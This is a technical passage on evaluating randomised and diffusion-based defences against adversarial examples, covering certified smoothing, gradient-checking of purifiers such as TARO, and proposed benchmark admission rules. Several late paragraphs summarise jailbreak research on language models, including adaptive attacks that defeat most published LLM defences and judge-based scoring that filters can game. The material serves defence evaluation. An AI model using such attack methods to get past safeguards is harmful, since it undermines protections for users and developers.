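Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. During training, a diffusion model sees images of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, where η is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number *t* increases. To certify an image, the evaluator does the following:

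1. Find the step *t* at which the diffusion model expects the chosen amount of noise, which is where $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once, to get its best estimate of the original image.
4. Classify that estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, count the labels, and calculate the radius.

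This method is a form of purification with a provable guarantee. On ImageNet, it certified 71.1% accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues had reached 49%. Its accuracy on clean images was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier without the added noise or denoiser.

The diffusion model denoised images better than a network trained for one noise level. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained only at that level.

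### Why more denoising steps do not help automatically

DiffPure's denoising steps use only the noisy image, so they are part of *f* and the proof still holds for a vote over many runs. It is hard to certify a useful radius with a reasonable amount of compute.

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognised images better after one denoising step than after the full random process. Each random step adds new noise, which can destroy information about the original image, and the model fills the gaps with invented detail. The result looks sharper but may show a different object, which lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius. A deterministic procedure with 18 steps, which adds no new noise, raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% with one step to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

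With 100,000 copies, certifying a 100-step purifier takes 10 million denoising steps per image. That is 50 times as many forward steps as the earlier attack with 100 iterations and 20 draws, although certification needs no backward steps.

Guided purifiers raise a different problem. Each time they return to the original image, they also bring back part of the attacker's perturbation. The noise from the first step can't hide a perturbation that the purifier sees again later. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, solved this with accounting methods from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random computation reveals about its input. If the purifier looks at the image *k* times through noise of sizes $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, the looks together count as one look through noise of size σ, where

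$$\frac1{\sigma^2}=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac1{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the purifier uses the input 100 times, each time with added noise of standard deviation 0.25, this counts as using it once with noise of 0.025. For the same vote, the certified radius is then a tenth of what a single use at 0.25 would give. Shpilevskiy and colleagues fix a total budget in advance and stop the guidance once the purifier has used up that budget.

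They compared their method with the one-step denoiser and with DensePure, an earlier method that certifies an unguided multi-step purifier. The figures are the share of 250 ImageNet photographs on which the vote was right with enough confidence to certify a nonzero radius.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoiser | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
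| DensePure, five denoised versions of each noisy copy | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided purifier | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Guided purifier, five versions | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The extra steps helped only at high noise, and mainly when the method took a vote among five denoised versions. When both methods use five versions, their results differ by at most three photographs, which is too few to show that guidance improves the certificate.

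### Certified and attack-based figures side by side

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest recent certified accuracies. Its method uses a search similar to PGD to find noise that the one-step denoiser handles badly, then trains the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares the paper's CIFAR-10 results with earlier ones and with the best attack-based figure on the RobustBench package page, all in the ℓ₂ norm.

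| Model | Type of figure | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Certified | 75.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, fine-tuned | Certified | 91.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Certified | 75.2% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| RobustBench leader, adversarially trained | Attack-based | 95.54% | 84.97% | not ranked |

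The clean accuracies are for the settings used at radius 0.5. The 2025 work improved the results at larger radii, but the 2022 figure at 0.5 is still higher. The 2022 model used a larger classifier pretrained on additional data. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about four points.

At radius 0.5, the best certified figure is 19.5 points below the best attack-based one. The certified figure is a lower bound, the attack-based figure is an upper bound, and they come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much less robust the smoothed model is. The true robust accuracy of the fine-tuned 2022 model could be anywhere from 65.5% to its clean accuracy of 91.2%. The 2025 model's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 75.2%, so it is almost certainly less robust than the RobustBench leader, unless AutoAttack has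 badly overestimated the robustness of the leader, which is an ordinary static network.

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. They tested only 100 photographs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. The RobustBench package page has no ℓ₂ ranking for ImageNet to compare these results with.

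Some newer results should be treated with more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, with certification almost ten times faster. These radii are in the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, so the figures don't belong in the table. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its results are proofs about the real network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

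### RobustBench's exception

On the RobustBench package page, Croce and colleagues exempt provable defences from their criticism, giving Cohen's method as an example. They also accept submissions of verifiably robust models, and mention one on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. They refer readers to other work for methods aimed at verified robustness.

The exception has little practical effect for randomised smoothing, because the requirement for a deterministic forward pass has no stated exemption and the leaderboard does not rank by certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues left out lower bounds because they are often far too low, especially when developers did not train the model for certification. That is a good reason to rank adversarially trained networks by attack, but a weaker one for stochastic defences, because their upper bounds from attacks have often been wrong by tens of points.

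### Which defences a proof can assess

An evaluator can certify a stochastic defence without designing an attack if the defence first adds Gaussian noise of a known size and no later step uses the original image. The one-step denoiser qualifies, as does DiffPure if the evaluator scores the majority vote over repeated runs. ADP averages probabilities instead of counting labels, but it also qualifies, under a more general theorem that Cohen and colleagues cite. Guided purifiers qualify only if the evaluator accounts for every use of the original image.

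The proof does not cover random rotation, cropping or BaRT as published. A developer could add Gaussian noise before these transformations, since the proof holds for any *f*, but the guarantee would come from the added noise. The original transformations would help only if they made the noisy images easier to classify.

For small models the computation is manageable. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), which seeks to avoid repeated sampling, puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The one-step denoiser of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 CIFAR-10 images a second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes, and the full test set would take 14 days on one processor. Du, Hill and Cai's attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, or 125 days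 for the full test set, and produced only an upper bound.

The defence also needs more computation at prediction time, because the guarantee is for a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Accuracy on clean images falls too. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues used fell from 97.9% accuracy to 91.2% after they fine-tuned it and added noise, denoising and a vote.

For ADP and DiffPure, the certificate would not settle the main dispute. Their published robust accuracies are for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which can have an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74. With ADP's noise of 0.25, a vote over 100,000 copies can certify an ℓ₂ radius of at most 0.95. An evaluator who wants to know whether ADP's robust accuracy at 8/255 is really 33% still needs an attack.

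## Setting the rules for admission to a benchmark

Certificates can't yet replace attacks at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, so a benchmark that admits dynamic defences has to publish upper bounds on robust accuracy that may be far too high. Its maintainers must decide how much evidence to demand before they list a figure, and what to do when a better attack lowers it.

### The dispute over exclusion

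When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, they chose reliable figures over openness. Croce and colleagues later questioned that choice in a study of nine test-time defences. They found that none of the nine did well, but still called the approach promising. Their remedy was better advice for evaluators, not new admission rules.

Wang and colleagues reported that their defence, DENT, scored more than 15 points above the top of the leaderboard, but RobustBench disqualified it because it optimises at test time. They argued that progress could depend on a new benchmark with rules for how both attacks and defences may adapt.

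DENT's later history supports RobustBench's caution. If RobustBench had admitted DENT and tested it only with AutoAttack, DENT would have taken first place, yet Chen and colleagues later found that it adds almost nothing to its static model. But excluding DENT also means that the leaderboard has no entry where readers could find the corrected figure, while the original paper still gives the high one.

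Earlier benchmarks show how much the rules matter. DEEPSEC, which Croce and colleagues discuss, tested many combinations of attacks and defences but reported average performance over the attacks instead of the worst case. If five attacks left a defence at 90% accuracy and a sixth left it at zero, the average would be 75%, but an attacker would use the sixth. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 closed on a fixed date, so they could identify only the best defences at that time.

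Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is becoming harder as researchers turn from image classifiers to language models. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim and a numerical limit, and researchers can measure its success by counting wrong labels. Even so, robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer tried to block, have no comparable limit. Another language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as this judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

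Dynamic image defences share some of these difficulties, such as unreliable automatic attacks, but they still have fixed labels and perturbation limits, which makes them one of the easier cases in which to agree on a standard.

### What the published guidance asks for

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* first recommends that developers state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, because otherwise no experiment could disprove their claim of robustness. They should then work out which attacks might defeat the defence and show that each fails. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because other researchers chose those settings for older defences.

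The guidance also restricts people who attack a defence. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an ℓ₂ norm of at most 1.5, an attack with a larger norm does not refute the claim. Neither does an attack that satisfies only an ℓ∞ limit, although it may reveal a practical weakness.

In the 2022 study, Croce and colleagues added six recommendations for defences that optimise at test time:

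- Transfer attacks from the static model and from other robust models. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
- Use black-box attacks to check that the defence is more robust than its static model. Some should use class scores, and others only the predicted label.
- Run strong gradient attacks through the whole defence where possible, with several losses and restarts.
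- If the gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try several approximations.
- Average over random draws, or fix the random seed at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the particular defence. It should do more damage than attacks that ignore the defence.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* adds exact gradients and a separate validation stage, in which the evaluator scores saved images on fresh draws. Du, Hill and Cai point out that the result also depends on how many adversarial candidates the evaluator tries for each image, and on whether the attack returns its last candidate or the one with the highest loss.

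A careful evaluator can follow the guidance above, but a benchmark also needs pass marks, and none of the three publications provides a full set.

### Turning advice into admission rules

The experiments on purifiers and other dynamic defences suggest some workable rules. The second column of the table gives existing advice or practice. The third gives inferences from the experiments, and its numerical thresholds are starting points for discussion.

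| Decision | Existing advice or practice | Possible rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Score saved images on enough fresh draws (Du, Hill and Cai) | Score the submitted system on 50 fresh draws, and report the average, the vote and ten attempts | 50 more predictions per image, without gradients |
| Attacker's access | Everything except fresh random numbers (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*) | The same, with one fixed configuration for every attack and each image processed alone | Excludes defences that need a batch |
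| Gradients | Exact where possible (Du, Hill and Cai) | Compare them with measured changes in the loss | A few hundred predictions |
| Attack budget | Tune the attack to the defence (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*) | At least 100 steps with 20 draws each, and a fall of less than one point when either number doubles | Five times the computation of one attack |
| Static baseline | Check that the defence beats its static model (Croce and colleagues) | Use the same images and the best attack on each model, and report running times | Small |
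| Test of the attack | An adaptive attack should beat a generic one (Croce and colleagues) | Add a planted-example test, or explain why it doesn't suit the defence | Many extra runs of the defence |
| Code and weights | A public paper, and weights shared at least with the maintainers (Croce and colleagues) | Public code and weights with a standard interface | Excludes some commercial systems |
| Compute cap | No general figure | All attack runs on 512 images within a week on eight graphics processors | Excludes the slowest defences |
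| Outside attacks | Invited for every entry (Croce and colleagues) | Accept saved images that the maintainers can check | Maintainers' time |
| Downgrading | Unverified entries may be removed (Croce and colleagues) | Lower the score after any valid attack, and review untested entries after a year | A good defence may lose its status because nobody tested it |

#### One system and one configuration

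The benchmark has to score the system that a user would run. If a defence takes a vote over 20 purified copies, those 20 runs are part of the model and count towards its running time. A developer also can't choose one setting for PGD and another for BPDA, because a user wouldn't know which attack produced an image.

Batch defences need further rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge open questions about when a defence like DENT should reset and how it should group its inputs. They point out that cloud services already process images in batches, so a ban would exclude a realistic use. A first version of the standard could still require defences to process each image alone, since there is no agreement about who controls the rest of the batch.

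#### Checking the gradient

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, show why a benchmark should require proof that the gradients are correct. They re-examined CLIPure, a purifier that solves an optimisation problem for each image. Its two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. After they corrected the gradient calculation, both versions scored 0.0%.

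The error is easy to make. Each update of such a purifier follows a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, as with the energy-based purifier. By default, PyTorch, the software library most researchers use for this work, discards the information needed to compute them. The program then treats the purifier's correction as a constant and runs without an error message. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that averaging over more random draws doesn't restore the missing derivatives.

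A maintainer could catch this by comparing the computed gradient with a measured change. With the random numbers *r* fixed, a small step *h* in a random direction *v* should satisfy

$$\frac{L(x+hv;r)-L(x-hv;r)}{2h}\approx v^\top\nabla_xL(x;r)$$

Each comparison takes two predictions, so testing ten directions on each of ten images would take 200. The maintainer should try several values of *h*, because rounding errors spoil the comparison when *h* is too small. If the two sides agree only when *h* is tiny, the defence's output may change in jumps, and even an exact gradient could then mislead the attack.

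#### Choosing a budget that someone can pay for

A fixed number of attack steps is easy to enforce but can't suit every defence. Doubling the number of steps in one run and the number of random draws in another gives evidence of whether the attack's result has levelled off. *ADBM*'s attack on DiffPure would pass this test, since neither change lowered the result by more than a fraction of a point. The ten-step attacks on compression defences in *Keep It Real* would fail it by a wide margin.

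The original attack and the two longer runs together need five times the computation of one attack. At 18 minutes per image for DiffPure, they would take about 32 days for 512 images on one processor, or four days on eight. DiffPure on CIFAR-10 would therefore fall within the cap in the table. Evaluations on larger photographs would probably exceed it unless the maintainers accepted a smaller sample, since one of Liu and colleagues' attacks on such photographs took 79 minutes of processor time per image.

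The benchmark should report each score's margin of error, which is about four percentage points for 512 images. It should avoid ranking entries whose scores differ by less than this margin, unless a comparison on the same images shows a reliable difference between them.

#### Code that others can attack

RobustBench doesn't require developers to publish their weights, as long as the maintainers can test them. This works when a standard attack is reliable. Evaluating dynamic defences depends more on outside attackers, who need the actual system. When Croce and colleagues studied closed-loop control, they found no public weights and some undocumented settings, so they trained their own network and searched for settings that roughly reproduced the published results. Their copy did worse than the original even under the developers' type of attack, so a dispute about the defence could easily have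 turned into one about whether the copy was faithful.

A wide choice of public models also makes it easier to test new attacks. Croce and colleagues report that researchers had tested new attacks on two well-known robust networks so often that the best two attacks on one of them differed by only 0.03 percentage points. They suspected that some attacks had become specialised to those networks.

### TARO under these rules

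TARO is a useful test case because its developers took evaluation seriously enough to expose the error in CLIPure, and they report a result under a stronger gradient than the one in their main tests. It is an inner-optimisation purifier that works with an existing classifier and a pretrained diffusion model. The basic version, TARO-2, repeats the following steps, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests:

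1. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate a clean image from each copy. The estimate from the less noisy copy, $u_f$, keeps more detail but may also keep part of the attacker's perturbation. The other estimate, $u_c$, loses more of both.
3. Combine the estimates into a target, $u=u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$.
4. Move the current image towards the target.

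In these tests γ is 1.4, so the target lies beyond $u_f$ and exaggerates the detail that the heavier noise removed. A variant called TARO-2-AA adds a second model trained on adversarial perturbations.

The table gives TARO-2's results on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and the usual limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 20 steps, approximate gradient | 512 per trial | 93.41% | 88.27% |
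| BPDA with EOT, 50 steps | 512 per trial | 90.62% | 88.90% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, gradient through every update | 128 | 90.62% | 71.09% |

The main result of 88.27% would put TARO-2 almost 15 points above the best RobustBench entry in April 2026, but the 71.09% in the last row would put it slightly below. With 128 images, the margin of error around 71.09% is about eight points. Sampling error therefore can't explain the 17-point fall from the main result, but TARO-2 could still be above or below the best RobustBench entry.

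The ranking of purifiers also changes. In the main results table, an older purifier called Score-Opt-O scored 64.96%, more than 23 points below TARO-2. In the AutoAttack test it scored 74.22%, about three points above TARO-2. TARO-2 therefore loses its large lead, but the new difference is only four images, too few to show which purifier is better.

#### The missing attack

The paper reports PGD with an approximate gradient and AutoAttack with the full gradient, but not PGD with the full gradient, which is the combination most likely to lower the score further. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD in *ADBM*'s test of DiffPure with exact gradients, so TARO-2's 71.09% is probably a loose upper bound.

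The missing test is affordable. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws would pass images through the diffusion model about

$$100\times20\times20\times2=80{,}000$$

times, where the last two factors are TARO's updates and its two estimates per update. That is less than half of what the same attack on DiffPure needs, and several groups have run attacks of that size.

Wesego and Rooshenas did check one possible source of broken gradients. TARO treats the target as fixed while it updates the image. If it used plain gradient descent with step size η on the squared distance to the target, each update of the image *z* would be

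$$z_{i+1}=(1-2\eta)z_i+2\eta\,u(z_i)$$

An attacker also has to differentiate $u(z_i)$. If the software treats the target as fixed during the attack, only the first term contributes, and for a small step size the computed derivative is a positive multiple of the identity. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack becomes the same as BPDA with the identity, which is often weak against diffusion purifiers.

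To rule this out, they removed the fixed-target step from the defence, and measured robust accuracy fell from 88.27% to 86.51%. But they report this comparison for the PGD test, whose gradient was already approximate, so it doesn't show what would happen with an exact gradient.

Another result suggests that the ℓ∞ attack was weak. TARO-2's robust accuracy was lower under an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, at 69.21%, than under the ℓ∞ limit. DiffPure shows the opposite pattern in the same paper, with 51.25% under the ℓ∞ limit and 82.11% under the ℓ₂ limit. A perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5 changes colour values by a root mean square of about 2.3/255, so many of the successful ℓ₂ perturbations may lie almost entirely within the ℓ∞ limit. An evaluator could clip each change to 8/255 and test the images again with very little computation.

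#### Which rules TARO-2 meets

| Possible rule | Result | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh validation draws | Unclear | Attack and defence each use 20 draws, but the paper doesn't describe rescoring saved images |
| Attacker knows the defence | Meets | The stated target is the purifier and classifier together |
| One fixed configuration | Fails | The maximum noise setting is 0.25 for PGD and 0.5 for BPDA |
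| Correct gradients | Unclear | One test uses the full gradient, with no numerical comparison reported |
| Converged attack | Fails | PGD stops after 20 steps, with no longer run reported |
| Static baseline | Partly meets | The classifier alone has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, but there is no slowdown figure |
| Test of the attack | Fails | No planted-example test |
| Public code and weights | Unclear | The paper mentions supplementary code and pretrained networks |
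| Compute cap | Probably meets | The estimated attack needs fewer diffusion passes than one on DiffPure |
| Outside attack | Not yet met | The developers ran all the reported attacks on TARO |

TARO's running time also needs clearer reporting. The published figure is 1.38 seconds for five updates on a batch of 128 images, but the main CIFAR-10 tests use 20 updates and 20 draws for the defence. If the time grows in proportion, a prediction takes 80 times as long as the published figure, or about 0.86 seconds per image. A user who runs TARO only once per image would save most of that time but would have a different defence from the one tested.

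TARO-2-AA has a stronger claim. It scored 86.91% in the main PGD test and 87.50% under AutoAttack with the full gradient, so the better gradient did not expose the weakness seen in TARO-2. However, the second figure comes from 128 images and the same doubtful search method. The variant also used different step sizes against PGD and BPDA, and the paper's lists of settings omit the AutoAttack test. An independent PGD attack with exact gradients on one fixed version would be much more informative than another average over the existing tests.

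### Exclusion, a separate track or provisional listing

Continuing to exclude dynamic preprocessing defences requires the least work from the maintainers and protects the main ranking. But it lets each developer choose an evaluation and makes readers search the literature for later attacks. For TARO-2, a reader could easily remember the 88.27% in the main results and miss the 71.09% further on.

A separate track would list corrected results permanently without mixing them with those of static models. RobustBench could accommodate one, since it already keeps separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ₂ attacks, and common image corruptions such as noise and blur. The corruptions leaderboard reports average accuracy because there is no attacker. A track for dynamic defences could likewise have its own metric, and it could show the static baseline beside every score.

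The main objection is the amount of work required. Testing ten diffusion purifiers a year, at 32 processor-days each, would take 320 processor-days, not counting the work of designing attacks by hand. Developers could run the attacks and submit the adversarial images, and the maintainers could check the scores with little computation. But this would only confirm that the images respect the limit and fool the defence as often as the developer claims. The maintainers couldn't tell whether the developer had searched hard for more effective images, so they would still need to run at least one strong attack themselves.

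Provisional listing allows for the possibility that this attack is incomplete. For static models, RobustBench has similarly let developers temporarily list a result without supplying weights. The maintainers marked the result as unverified and reserved the right to remove it. For dynamic defences, the robustness itself would be uncertain. The entry could show the lowest known accuracy, its margin of error, and whether anyone outside the developer's team had attacked the defence.

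People may cite a provisional score as if it were established. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that Chao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for attacks on language models, shows both the attraction and the risk of an open approach. It includes SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters several copies of a prompt and relies on the majority of the responses. The benchmark's original results for SmoothLLM came from transfer attacks, which in this case were jailbreaks prepared for undefended models. A low success rate for these attacks doesn't show how the defence would cope with an attacker who prepares for it.

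In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 other defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of these defences. The defences relied mainly on instructions, extra training, filters or hidden information, so the result is only indirect evidence about random preprocessing. Rando and colleagues count random preprocessing among the improvised defences whose security nobody can yet quantify formally.

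An expiry date would limit the damage from an untested score. If nobody outside the developer's team has attacked an entry after a year, the benchmark could move it to an archive, where the old result would stay visible because it is still useful information. Leaving the entry in the ranking would repeat RobustML's problem of claims that nobody checks. A good defence could lose its place for lack of volunteers, but a new independent attack could restore it.

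A separate track with provisional entries therefore seems better than fully admitting dynamic defences or continuing to leave them unlisted, provided that someone funds the testing. The main leaderboard could keep its restrictions. TARO-2 would enter the new track only after its developers fixed one configuration and supplied a converged attack with checked gradients. Until then, the maintainers could list it as awaiting evaluation, with 71.09% as the lowest published figure and no rank.
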